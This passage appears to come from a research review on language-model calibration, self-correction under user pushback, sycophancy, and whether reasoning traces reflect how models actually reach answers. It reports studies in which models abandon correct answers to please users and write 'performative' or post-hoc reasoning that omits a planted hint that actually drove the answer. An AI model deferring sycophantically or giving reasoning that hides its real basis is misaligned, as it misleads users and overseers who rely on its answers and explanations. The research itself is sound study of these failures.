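Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend moving a model's answer into the user's message before asking how confident the model is. This requires no training and lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) on every measure. On the seven-step scale, the chat models became better calibrated than the base models.

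The lower ECE does not necessarily mean that the models became better at telling right options from wrong ones. Three quarters of the options were wrong, so lowering confidence in every option would also reduce ECE. The researchers do not report AUROC, which would have tested this directly. The change was not uniform, however, because the models gave many wrong options almost no confidence when these were attributed to the user but up to 60% when they were attributed to the models themselves.

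Relabelling also worked when the model rated a single answer instead of a list of options, lowering the average ECE by 6 to 18 points on school arithmetic and an open-ended version of MMLU. It had a similar effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the ordinary MMLU questions. GPT-5.2 was more confident in answers in its own turn than in the user's answers, by 8 points on P(True), 11 on a stated percentage and 22 on the seven-step scale.

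### Authorship or position in the conversation

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues inserted each option into the model's turn, including those it would never have chosen, so the model had not written most of the answers presented as its own. One prompt also asked about "your answer", while the other asked about "the answer". The gap in confidence could therefore come from the answer's position in the conversation, from telling the model who wrote it, or from both.

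Other evidence suggests that position matters more. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) kept the text of an answer fixed and told 40 model versions either that they had written it or that another assistant had. The models rated the answer's reliability 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when told they had written it. In the matching test of correction, 34 versions fixed every wrong answer whichever author the prompt named. With no failures under either label, that test could not have detected a bias, but the difference in ratings is small.

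Moving the text had a much larger effect in *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025), which placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply and let 14 open models continue. One model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it was in the user's message, but when the claim was in its own reply, it stopped there. On average, the models' success rate was 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in their own reply. A model that recovered from 60% of the errors in a user's message would thus recover from only about 21% in its own reply.

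Most of those errors were planted. Tsui took mistakes that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving an answer into the user's message may therefore make confidence more accurate without correcting many real mistakes.

The small effect in Satla and Nagaraj seems to conflict with the experiment in which Gemma's bias disappeared once the prompt named another model. However, one experiment measured ratings of reliability and the other measured choices between two options. The note that the other model's accuracy was unknown may also have contributed to the difference. There is stronger evidence that models favour answers that appear in their own turn than that they favour answers because they wrote them.

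### How one model can do both

The same model can show both entrenchment and overcorrection because different parts of the prompt cause them. Seeing its first answer raises the model's confidence in that answer, and being contradicted lowers it too far. When the prompt contains both the answer and a contradiction, the two errors partly cancel.

In the earlier example, the model started at 80% confidence and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagreed. If Gemma can see its first answer, its confidence in that answer rises by about 0.21 on average. After allowing for this boost, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma gave opposing advice twice the weight it should, which lowers confidence by 0.34 instead of 0.17. The result is 0.8 + 0.21 − 0.34 = 0.67, close to the correct 0.63 because the two errors mostly cancel. This calculation is only rough, since the full boost would raise 80% confidence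 above 100%.

On average, Gemma 3 27B was 14 points too confident when the advice was blank and 34 points too doubtful when its answer was hidden. With a visible answer and opposing advice, its confidence was only one point above the ideal observer's, so an experimenter who tested only that condition might wrongly conclude that the model updates correctly. In GPT-4o, the overreaction to disagreement was much stronger than the overconfidence, and the model switched answers in 83.8% of cases even when its first answer was visible.

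This may explain some of the conflicting results on self-review. A prompt that only asks the model to answer again leaves its first answer visible and unchallenged, which favours entrenchment. A prompt to find problems with the answer may act more like opposing advice. That would fit GPT-3.5's tendency to abandon right answers on everyday questions after such a prompt, though nobody measured its confidence. This extension of the two-turn results is plausible but untested, because those experiments did not include written criticism.

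### What the task leaves out

The experiments are better evidence about confidence than about whether revision improves answers, because the adviser was fictional. Kumaran and colleagues chose its answer to fit each condition and tested every question with both agreeing and opposing advice at every stated accuracy. Gemma was right about 75% of the time, so opposing advice was wrong about 75% of the time, even when the prompt described the adviser as always correct.

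Following the advice was therefore bound to lower accuracy. If 75 of 100 first answers are right and the model changes 85, it can keep at most 15 right answers and repair at most 25 wrong ones, so its final score cannot exceed 40. A model that believes its adviser is highly accurate ought to follow it, so this does not show poor judgment. However, the switching rates do not measure whether models take good advice in practice.

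The ideal observer is also an approximation. Its formula treats the adviser's mistakes as independent of the model's, but according to the prompt, both had trained on exactly the same data. Two such models might well make the same mistakes, which would change how much an adviser's disagreement should count.

The two-option format makes the calculations simple but leaves out most of what happens in a real review. With only two options, doubting one answer means favouring the other, but in open-ended work a model can doubt its answer without having a better one. Kumaran and colleagues extended the test to factual questions with four options. They fitted a statistical model to Gemma 3 12B's behaviour on those questions, using its initial confidence, the advice and whether its answer was visible. The fitted model also predicted Gemma's confidence well on multiple-choice arithmetic, so the pattern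 isn't limited to questions about latitude.

The pattern doesn't hold for every model either. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when it disagreed (33.7%), so the researchers did not analyze it further. The other models are now old, and apart from GPT-5.2 there is little evidence here about recent commercial systems. Kumaran (2026) found in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that stated confidence predicts whether a model will keep an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right, while token probabilities track correctness more closely. The two-turn results rely on token probabilities, so they may not apply to the percentages that a model reports to its users.

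## What happens when someone disputes the answer

A user who writes "I don't think that's right" adds social pressure and possibly information, so the model is no longer correcting itself unaided. A user who objects could know something, and one who names another answer or gives a reason adds new material to the prompt. If people object to wrong answers more often than to right ones, then by Bayes' rule an objection should lower the model's confidence somewhat. Experimenters have to separate the effects of pressure and information before they can learn much about how a model revises from a changed answer.

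*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) was the first large count of how often models change their answers when challenged. In its FlipFlop experiment, ten models answered classification questions and then received one of five challenges. They changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. All ten were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Accuracy still fell because most models had more right answers to lose. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7 points on average, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23. The experiment did not measure confidence, so it can't show whether the models recalibrated or replaced one confident answer with another.

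### Disputing an answer without supplying another

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the effect of disputing an answer from the effect of any answer the user supplies. After a model answered a short factual question, Tran varied only the user's next message. The user asked again, agreed, objected, or gave an answer that was either right or plausible but wrong. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 TriviaQA questions, of which it first answered 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly.

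| User's second message | Wrong answers turned right (of 81) | Right answers turned wrong (of 119) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| Objects, names no answer | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| Names the right answer | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| Objects and names the right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| Names a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

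The model rarely corrected a wrong answer unless the user named the right one. Tran claims more broadly in the abstract that answers almost never change in response to the "speech act" (asking, agreeing or objecting) alone. That is true of corrections, but an objection that named no answer turned 60% of the right answers wrong. Some right answers also appear to turn wrong when the user names the right one, but Tran traces most of those cases to the grading program.

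A model that accepts a right answer from a user may not have recognized that it is right. When the user named an answer without objecting, Qwen2.5-7B accepted the right answer in 70% of the cases where it had been wrong, and switched to a wrong answer in 65% of the cases where it had been right. When the user also objected, it was far more selective, with rates of 80% and 25%, a difference Tran does not explain. Microsoft's Phi-4 was even more selective after an objection, adopting 50 right answers and giving up only eight of its own.

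The main contrast held across models and wordings. In every full-size combination of model and dataset that Tran kept, naming the right answer repaired at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. Tran also tried 27 everyday paraphrases of the messages. Those that named the right answer repaired errors on 27.5% of the questions, compared with 2.6% for those that named no answer.

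### Errors that survive a second asking

Asking again had corrected none of the 81 errors, so Tran tested whether a third message could correct them, using all 81. Naming the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of them, depending on the phrasing. The table gives the share of errors corrected, with one plain phrasing in the last column.

| Model | Errors | Asks again | Fresh chat | Option to abstain | User offers no answer ("I don't know") | User names the right answer |
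|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, larger set | 230 | 3% | 5% | 0% | 3% | 92% |
| Llama-3-8B | 160 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 9% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 139 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 92% |

Asking Qwen2.5-7B repeatedly helped little, as it had corrected only three of its 81 errors by the tenth turn. The lower four rows are replications for which Tran fixed the questions, messages and decision rule in advance. Under that rule, a message containing no answer would count against the finding if it led a model to correct at least 15% of its errors. None did under the planned scoring, though an alternative scoring put Llama-3-8B's "I don't know" result at exactly 15%. Mistral's 72% is too high because it includes replies that named the right answer but rejected it, and a closer reading gives 55%.

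Tran also replaced the user's answer with a sentence retrieved from real documents. Models corrected 67% to 76% of their errors when the sentence contained the correct answer, and 2% to 12% when it did not. Sentences without the answer also led them to give up 22% to 70% of their correct answers, depending on the model.

The fresh-chat result is weaker evidence than it looks because Tran had the models always choose the most probable next token. Asking the same question in a new chat should therefore produce nearly the same answer, whether it is right or wrong.

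An option to abstain cannot repair an error, but it does provide some evidence about a model's confidence. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 94% of the persistent errors and on 62% of the right answers it had kept. If it did not abstain on any of its other right answers, about 43 of the 48 answers it still gave were right, or 90%, compared with 58% before it had the option. The model could evidently tell its right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, although it withheld most of the right ones too.

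### Four measures of confidence on the same conversations

Tran measured confidence in four ways on the same text: the stated percentage, the token probabilities, P(True) and a probe. Tran trained the probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's internal activations whether the model's first answer was right, then used it unchanged on the later turns. The table gives average changes for Qwen2.5-7B in percentage points.

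| User's second message | Accuracy | Verbalized | Token probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −2.5 | −10 | +14 | +1 | +15 |
| Agrees | −3 | −10 | +14 | 0 | +15 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | −15 | −17 | +2 | −26 | −3 |
| Objects and names the right answer | +25 | −15 | +9 | 0 | +17 |

The first row is strong evidence that asking again is not enough to recalibrate a model. Accuracy barely changed, so recalibration would have required confidence to move closer to the existing accuracy, mainly by falling on the wrong answers. None of the measures showed this. Verbalized confidence was already far too low, averaging 28% when 59% of the answers were right, and it fell further. On answers that stayed wrong, P(True) rose by about one point and the probe rose by 38. Token probability also rose, which Tran attributes to how fluently the model repeats itself.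 A researcher could report growing confidence or growing doubt from the same conversations, depending on the measure.

Calibration scores diverge in the same way. When the user objected and named a wrong answer, ECE fell from 0.50 to 0.38 for verbalized confidence and rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for token probability. The apparent improvement in verbalized confidence is misleading, because its average was 31 points below accuracy before the objection and 34 points below afterwards.

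P(True) degraded least. Its AUROC stayed at about 0.86, while that of token probability dropped from 0.85 to 0.63. When Qwen2.5-7B replaced a correct answer with the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by 85 points. The model gave the new answer but, when asked directly whether it was true, rated that as unlikely.

The disagreement between the measures recurs across models, but much of this detail comes from one model. On questions kept out of the probe's training, the probe's rise on persistent errors held up only for Qwen2.5-7B and, less strongly, Llama-3-8B. Stated confidence fell consistently only in Qwen2.5-7B, and it rose in Phi-4. The calibration scores come from a single model, dataset and type of message. Tran registered two hypotheses about confidence before the pilot. One failed and the other was inconclusive, so the confidence results are exploratory.

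The larger limit is that we can learn little from these results about a model that reworks a problem from the start. Tran asked the models for brief answers and, when asking again, told them not to change an answer unless they were sure it had been wrong. Tran didn't invite step-by-step reasoning in any of the third messages. Trivia questions are also unlikely to show the benefits of rethinking, since a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't work it out.

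### Calibration from one turn to the next

In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) computed ECE separately for each turn of a conversation. (This is a different group from the Zhang who counted flips in 29 open models.) The user challenged each answer in one of eight ways, including mild doubt, an insult, an appeal to what most people think and a suggested alternative. With confidence taken from token probabilities, Llama-3.1-8B's ECE rose between the first and second turns from 0.06 to 0.26 on TriviaQA, from 0.07 to 0.22 on science questions, and from 0.24 to 0.35 on questions from a search engine.

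Far more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and confidence was not a reliable sign of this. Of the conversations in which token probability rose, an average of 23.7% had gone from a right answer to a wrong one, which is worse than swapping answers at constant confidence. As in the studies of self-review, the longer preceding text may explain some of the rise in token probability, and the lost accuracy may explain some of the rise in ECE.

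To correct the scores, Zhang and colleagues trained a calibrator called MTCal. It is a small two-layer network that reads the language model's last-layer activations and outputs a confidence c, leaving the language model itself unchanged. ECE is unsuitable as a direct training target because sorting answers into bins is not a smooth operation. Instead, they sorted the answers at each turn t into bins by token probability, computed the accuracy of each bin k, and trained the network to minimize the average of

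(accuracy of bin k at turn t − c)².

On TriviaQA, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn ECE from 0.26 to 0.02, and first- and second-turn ECE stayed below 0.10 for all three models on all three datasets. The Brier score, which also depends on separating right answers from wrong ones, improved only from 0.22 to 0.20, so considerable doubt about individual answers remained.

In one conversation, the model correctly named Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster and repeated the answer after an objection and an insult. Its calibrated confidence rose from 65% to 69% and then 75%, but dropped to 44% when it switched to Henry of Grosmont. The earlier rise isn't necessarily entrenchment, because repeating an answer after an objection can be evidence that the answer is right.

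MTCal needs access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems. It also learned from users who challenged every answer, right or wrong. In conversations with users who mostly object to real mistakes, MTCal would assign too little confidence to changed answers.

### Arguments for a wrong answer

People who dispute an answer often give reasons. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of reasons with as little social pressure as possible. They instructed a model to argue for a wrong option on an MMLU exam question. In a new session, a model answered the question and, if it was right, saw the argument and answered again. When models saw arguments they had written themselves, Qwen3.5-35B gave up 17.5% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. Ten-sentence arguments were, on average, barely more effective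 than single sentences. The subject of the question mattered much more, and the share of right answers given up ranged from 21% in elementary mathematics to 81% in moral disputes.

In another condition, the prompt added that the model had produced the reasoning in an earlier session, when asked the same question. All seven models then flipped more often, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. This fits the finding that models favour answers they take to be their own, although here the tendency worked against the answer the model had just given. The flips may also have been reasonable, since a model that had earlier reasoned its way to another option would have grounds to doubt its new answer. The prompt did not mention that the researchers had instructed the model to argue for that option.

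On average, arguments from other models were no more likely to change a model's answer than its own arguments. Which model was challenged explained 77% of the variation in flip rates, and which model wrote the argument explained 12%. When Nikeghbal and colleagues picked, for each question, the argument that had flipped the most models, Qwen3.5-9B's flip rate rose by 24 points and GPT-5.1's by a statistically insignificant 2.4.

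The researchers did not test whether a good argument can correct a wrong answer, so a low flip rate could mean either sound judgment or stubbornness. They also switched off the models' reasoning modes and did not measure confidence.

### Debaters who both expect to win

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) measured models' confidence as they debated. Ten models took part in 60 three-round debates on policy questions, and after every speech each model privately estimated its probability of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones. Because only one side can win, the two sides' estimates should average 50% at every stage, however good the arguments are.

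In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at least 75% confident of winning. Prasad and Nguyen call this outcome mathematically impossible, but two well-calibrated debaters could occasionally both be that confident, because each model bet before seeing its opponent's latest speech. Well-calibrated debaters could not, however, average 83% confidence, as these models did.

Models debating copies of themselves raised their confidence of winning from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, they began at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%. Because that starting figure was correct, the rise clearly violates the rule against predictable drift. Prompting models to consider why the opponent might win cut the rise to about three points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, but left them about 20 points overconfident.

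The debaters had to defend an assigned side throughout, so this is evidence about entrenchment rather than about revising answers. Arguing a case may itself raise confidence in it, in people as well as models. In an earlier study, college debaters put their own chances of winning at 65% on average. The AI judges often disagreed about who had won, so the individual bets cannot be scored. The models all date from 2025 or earlier.

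### Deference or a warranted update

Researchers usually call it sycophancy when a model goes along with a user's view more than it should. Two papers from October 2026 examine what can be inferred about sycophancy from a changed answer. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, object to the usual measure, a single flip rate per model, because it doesn't distinguish corrections from capitulations. They replayed conversations with eleven commercial models about 760,000 times, comparing each with the same conversation without the user's challenge. The difference separates the effect of the challenge from the model's ordinary inconsistency.

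On 240 moral vignettes, how much a model was swayed by users who stated the opposite opinion was almost unrelated to how much it was swayed by users who merely disputed its verdict (the average rank correlation was −0.01). A fairly confident opinion raised GPT-5 mini's flip rate by 38 points, while a hedged objection raised it by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Effects were several times larger where a model's own repeated answers were nearly evenly split. This part of the pattern is reasonable, since the same evidence should change a close call more often than a settled one.

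The vignettes have no agreed answers, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic, asking whether a counter in a short program would pass a threshold after many rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected itself under pressure. It wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies without a challenge and in 70% to 91% under four of the six civil challenges, and roughly nine in ten of those challenged replies with calculations gave the right answer. After a hedged objection, it reversed its wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than its right ones. Haiku 4.5 mostly gave way without recalculating, and when a user offered an opinion, it reversed its right answers 16.5 points more often than its wrong ones.

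Sonnet 4.6 therefore corrected errors after an objection that came with no evidence, which Qwen2.5-7B did not do in Tran's experiment. The tasks differ in two ways that probably matter. A model can work through a program again but can't recover a forgotten fact that way, and when there are only two possible answers, disputing one implies the other. Having written steps to recheck does not guarantee a correction, however. When Huang and Zhang planted a derivation with one corrupted step, Sonnet 4.6 gave up the resulting wrong answer less readily under objections than when they planted only the wrong value.

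Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, dispute the common explanation that models yield in order to please. In their view, revising answers in light of the prompt is useful, but it fails when models give the user's word too much weight. Four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic also adopted wrong answers credited to experts, reference works or lookup tools, far more often than when the user merely stated a belief. The models followed a source more as its stated accuracy rose. When the user and a trusted source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its reply made little difference.

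The grader test is weaker evidence than the rest. Both versions of the prompt said that only factual correctness would count, which downplays approval even when the user is watching. Training on human approval could also leave a model with a habit of agreeing regardless of who is watching.

Some other evidence is also hard to reconcile with a single updating process. If there were one, models easily moved by opinions should also be easily moved by objections, but Huang and Zhang found no such link. Tran's P(True) figures are even harder to reconcile with it. A model that had truly updated towards the user's wrong answer would rate that answer as likely to be true, but Qwen2.5-7B rated it as unlikely. This looks like deference, although the finding rests on 30 flips in one small model.

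Shapira and colleagues also looked inside two small open models. They set to zero 1,000 weights, out of billions, chosen only for their part in yielding to users. The models then yielded less, but they also became less responsive to reliable sources, including when the source was right. Selecting weights from examples of reliable sources instead picked out about a third of the original 1,000, while repeating the original selection on fresh examples picked out 70–85%. The two behaviours therefore depend on some, but not all, of the same weights.

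Shapira and colleagues warn that a model may look less sycophantic only because it updates less. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from trusted sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. These averages don't show which model is better at judging suggestions. Half of the suggestions corrected an error and half contradicted a right answer, so a model would end up with half its answers right whether it always followed them or never did.

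The two papers also judge updates differently. Huang and Zhang score arithmetic flips by whether they move towards the truth. Shapira and colleagues hold that an update is warranted if the support available at the time justified it, even if the new answer turns out wrong. The second standard is the better one for judging a single reply, and it makes the answer depend on who is objecting. Suppose a model is 80% confident and users object to 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. After an objection, its confidence should be

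0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.44,

so it ought to doubt its answer, and switch if it has a good enough alternative. If users object to right and wrong answers equally often, it should stay at 80%. Most of these experiments create the second situation by objecting to everything, but the model has no way of knowing that. Some of what they count as deference could be reasonable trust in people who, outside the laboratory, usually object for a reason. That excuse doesn't cover the overweighting of advisers whose accuracy the prompt states, as in the two-turn experiments by Kumaran and colleagues.

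A fairer test gives a model both good and bad reasons to change. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how often four small open models dropped a right answer under unsupported pressure, and how often they corrected a wrong one after reading a relevant note. Llama-3.1-8B dropped 70.5% of its right answers and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones. The pressure message named a wrong answer, so by Tran's distinction it was more than a bare objection. All four models made fewer corrections when the same note appeared as the user's own claim, which is hard to explain as eagerness to please the user. Training models not to yield to pressure often made them less responsive to evidence too, but models that resist pressure do not always resist evidence. Before any such training, Qwen3-8B dropped only 17.1% of its right answers and still corrected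 53.7% of its wrong ones.

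## What reasoning traces and internal states show

Researchers can't tell from counts of changed answers whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or wrote reasons for one it had already settled on. To find out, they examine the text that reasoning models write before answering and the models' activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

### How often a trace changes its first answer

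Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep checking it at length. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often this checking changes the answer. They collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each of eight open models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems.

Another language model read each trace line by line and recorded every line that stated an answer or was a trivial step away from one, such as taking the last three digits of a number. This model did not have to solve the problem itself. People checked 426 of these candidate answers and judged that 94% had been extracted correctly. A program then marked each candidate right or wrong. Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate and the next a reflection.

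Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous candidate answer, and for most models under 2% corrected a wrong one. Final answers were on average 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first candidates, although the reflections used 17% to 48% of the tokens. The models also reflected more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 candidates per problem on MATH-500, the easiest set, and 3.7 on the 2025 AIME, a difficult competition.

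Kang and colleagues also trained two models on traces cut off at different points, from just after the first candidate answer to just after the sixth. Training on the traces with the most reflection gave about four points more accuracy than training on those with the least, but nearly all of that gain came from better first answers. Training on more examples of successful correction did not make the models better at correcting themselves.

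### Most first answers are right

A high confirmation rate is not evidence of rationalization if most of the answers were right. DeepSeek-R1, the largest model, got 89% of its first candidates right, and a perfect checker would have left all of those unchanged. A fairer measure is the number of wrong first answers corrected later in the trace, minus the number of right ones made wrong, as a share of all wrong first answers. The table gives this share for four of the models, calculated from their published accuracy figures.

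| Model | MATH-500, first → final accuracy | Errors removed | AIME 2025, first → final accuracy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.2% → 90.8% | 38% | 33.8% → 35.4% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% | 67.9% → 70.8% | 9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.9% → 93.9% | 33% | 74.5% → 77.0% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% | 85.8% → 86.2% | 3% |

Checking was therefore quite effective on the easier problems and did little on the hard ones. The low share of corrective reflections understates the benefit on easier problems because each trace contains many reflections. On 100 MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-8B would produce about 594 reflections and gain 5.2 correct answers. Those gains equal less than 1% of the reflections but remove two thirds of the errors. The extraction program also recorded every restatement of an answer, so repetition alone adds to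 the count of confirmations.

Some of the apparent first errors may be extraction mistakes. But when Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first candidate answer, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, more than doubling its errors, so the later reasoning was evidently improving some answers.

The count also leaves out mistakes that a model fixes before it reaches its first full answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined checks on intermediate steps and found that the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84% where a check led to an explicit correction. In the analysis by Kang and colleagues, such repairs show up only as a more accurate first answer.

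The objection is therefore sound, but it doesn't justify a rise in confidence after every check. On MATH-500, checking removed many of the wrong answers, so passing a check was evidence for an answer. On the AIME, most wrong answers survived, so a model that became much more confident after rechecking one would be entrenching an error. Kang and colleagues did not measure confidence, so we don't know whether the models did this.

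### Answers that a probe can read early

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model has settled on an answer while it is still weighing the options in its text. The study used three methods to predict the final answer from the first part of a reasoning trace. The first applied a probe to the model's activations up to that point. The second cut the trace short and made the model choose an option at once. The third gave only the text so far to a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could decline to name an answer if the text did not yet point to one.

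The probe, the forced answers and the monitor were tested on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the model's final choice well from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved gradually.

The researchers compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA. The gap between the benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on hard questions also lagged behind what the probe could read. On MMLU, the probe could read larger models' answers earlier, probably because those models could recall more of the facts without working anything out.

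In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% at every step. On one question, about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe kept the same option above 90% throughout. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

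Another trace shows a real change, on a question about what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, reaching about 90%. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and the text and the probe both moved to another option, so even a 90% probe reading does not mean the answer is final.

Signs of reconsideration in the text, such as backtracking or a sudden realization, appeared in 4.5% of steps in ordinary MMLU traces and 2.0% of steps in the 215 traces where confidence stayed high throughout, so they are some evidence of real uncertainty. According to the paper's abstract, these signs occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in belief, but that is too strong for a difference of about two to one. The timing was also inconsistent. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to write a reconsideration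 shortly after a jump in the probe's output as at other times. This was not true on GPQA, and in GPT-OSS the words seemed to come before the jump.

Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% on an MMLU question saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern with forced answers. The models moved from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often in a single step. The text after that did not change the answer's probability, and stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. Much of the later checking was therefore unnecessary for choosing the answer, though a reader could not have known this from the text.

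### Steering a model towards another answer

A stronger test is to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small Gemma and Qwen models and four kinds of yes/no question. They recorded activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model wrote any reasoning. They then averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for "no", which gave a direction w in activation space.

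The projection of a new question's activations onto w predicts the answer the model will give. The AUROC of this prediction was at least 0.98 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, and between 0.81 and 0.96 for judging whether statements about sport were plausible. It was only 0.69 to 0.88 for logic puzzles, where writing out the reasoning helped most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, solved 65% of the puzzles without written reasoning and 90% with it.

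To steer the model, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to its activations at every later token:

new activation = old activation + α × w,

with positive α pushing towards "yes" and negative α towards "no". This flipped answers more often than adding an equally large change in an unrelated direction. Some of the steered models then made up facts to fit. One had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible, but after steering it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and answered "yes". Others stated true premises and drew the opposite conclusion. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

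The invented facts, which look like rationalization, were not the typical result. In a random sample of 200 steered traces, the AI judge classified 47 as having false premises and a conclusion that followed from them, 40 as having true premises and a conclusion that did not follow, and 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow. Over half of the traces were thus bad reasoning of a kind that any large disturbance to the activations might cause. The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have directly influenced the choice of "yes" or "no" without changing any earlier commitment, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge.

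Their other tests suggest that models will change an early answer when the written reasoning points to a different one. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models seldom needed the reasoning to reach their answers. But replacing it with reasoning that contained a planted mistake changed 52% to 78% of the answers about anachronisms.

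Steering had almost no effect on the one reasoning model in the study, GPT-OSS 20B, even on the anachronism task, where the probe predicted its answers well. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models depend more on what they write. If so, the results for the small models may be weak evidence about self-correction in current reasoning models. Some post-hoc reasoning may also be justified. When a model is already confident, working everything out again wastes computation, and returning to its first view may be better than following a derivation that went wrong.

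### Answers that follow a hidden hint

*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) studies answers whose cause is known because the researchers planted it. They gave three open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, a tag marking one option as correct, or an earlier reply in the model's own turn giving that option. They counted the reasoning as motivated if the model chose the hinted option only when it saw the hint, and as aligned if it chose that option with or without it. They kept only traces that did not mention the hint.

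The earlier reply was the most effective hint. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in answers placed in their own turn. But here the prompt also included a request for the model to explain its reasoning, which encourages it to defend the answer.

A probe on the activations at the end of the trace distinguished motivated from aligned reasoning better than GPT-5-nano did from the full text. A probe on the activations before the first word of reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano. On the harder task of predicting which cases, out of all cases, would be motivated, the early probe's AUROC was 0.65 to 0.82, which is useful but far from reliable. GPT-5-nano is a small model, and a stronger model might have done better from the text.

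Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained a probe to identify which option the hint had named. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the trace, fell almost to chance in the middle, and rose to 95% at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer.

A motivated answer is not necessarily a bad one, since following an expert's suggestion can be reasonable. The problem is that the trace gives other reasons and omits the suggestion that changed the answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a related failure that occurs without any hint, in which the steps are often sound but the model settles on its answer before writing them, and the answer does not depend on them.

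### What a probe can and cannot prove

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that can predict the answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes this from selectivity and causal relevance. Selectivity means that the probe's success comes from the model's activations and not from the probe's own ability to learn the task. Causal relevance means that the model uses the information. The forced answers in *Reasoning Theater* are some evidence of selectivity, because they involve no trained probe and gave results much like the probe's.

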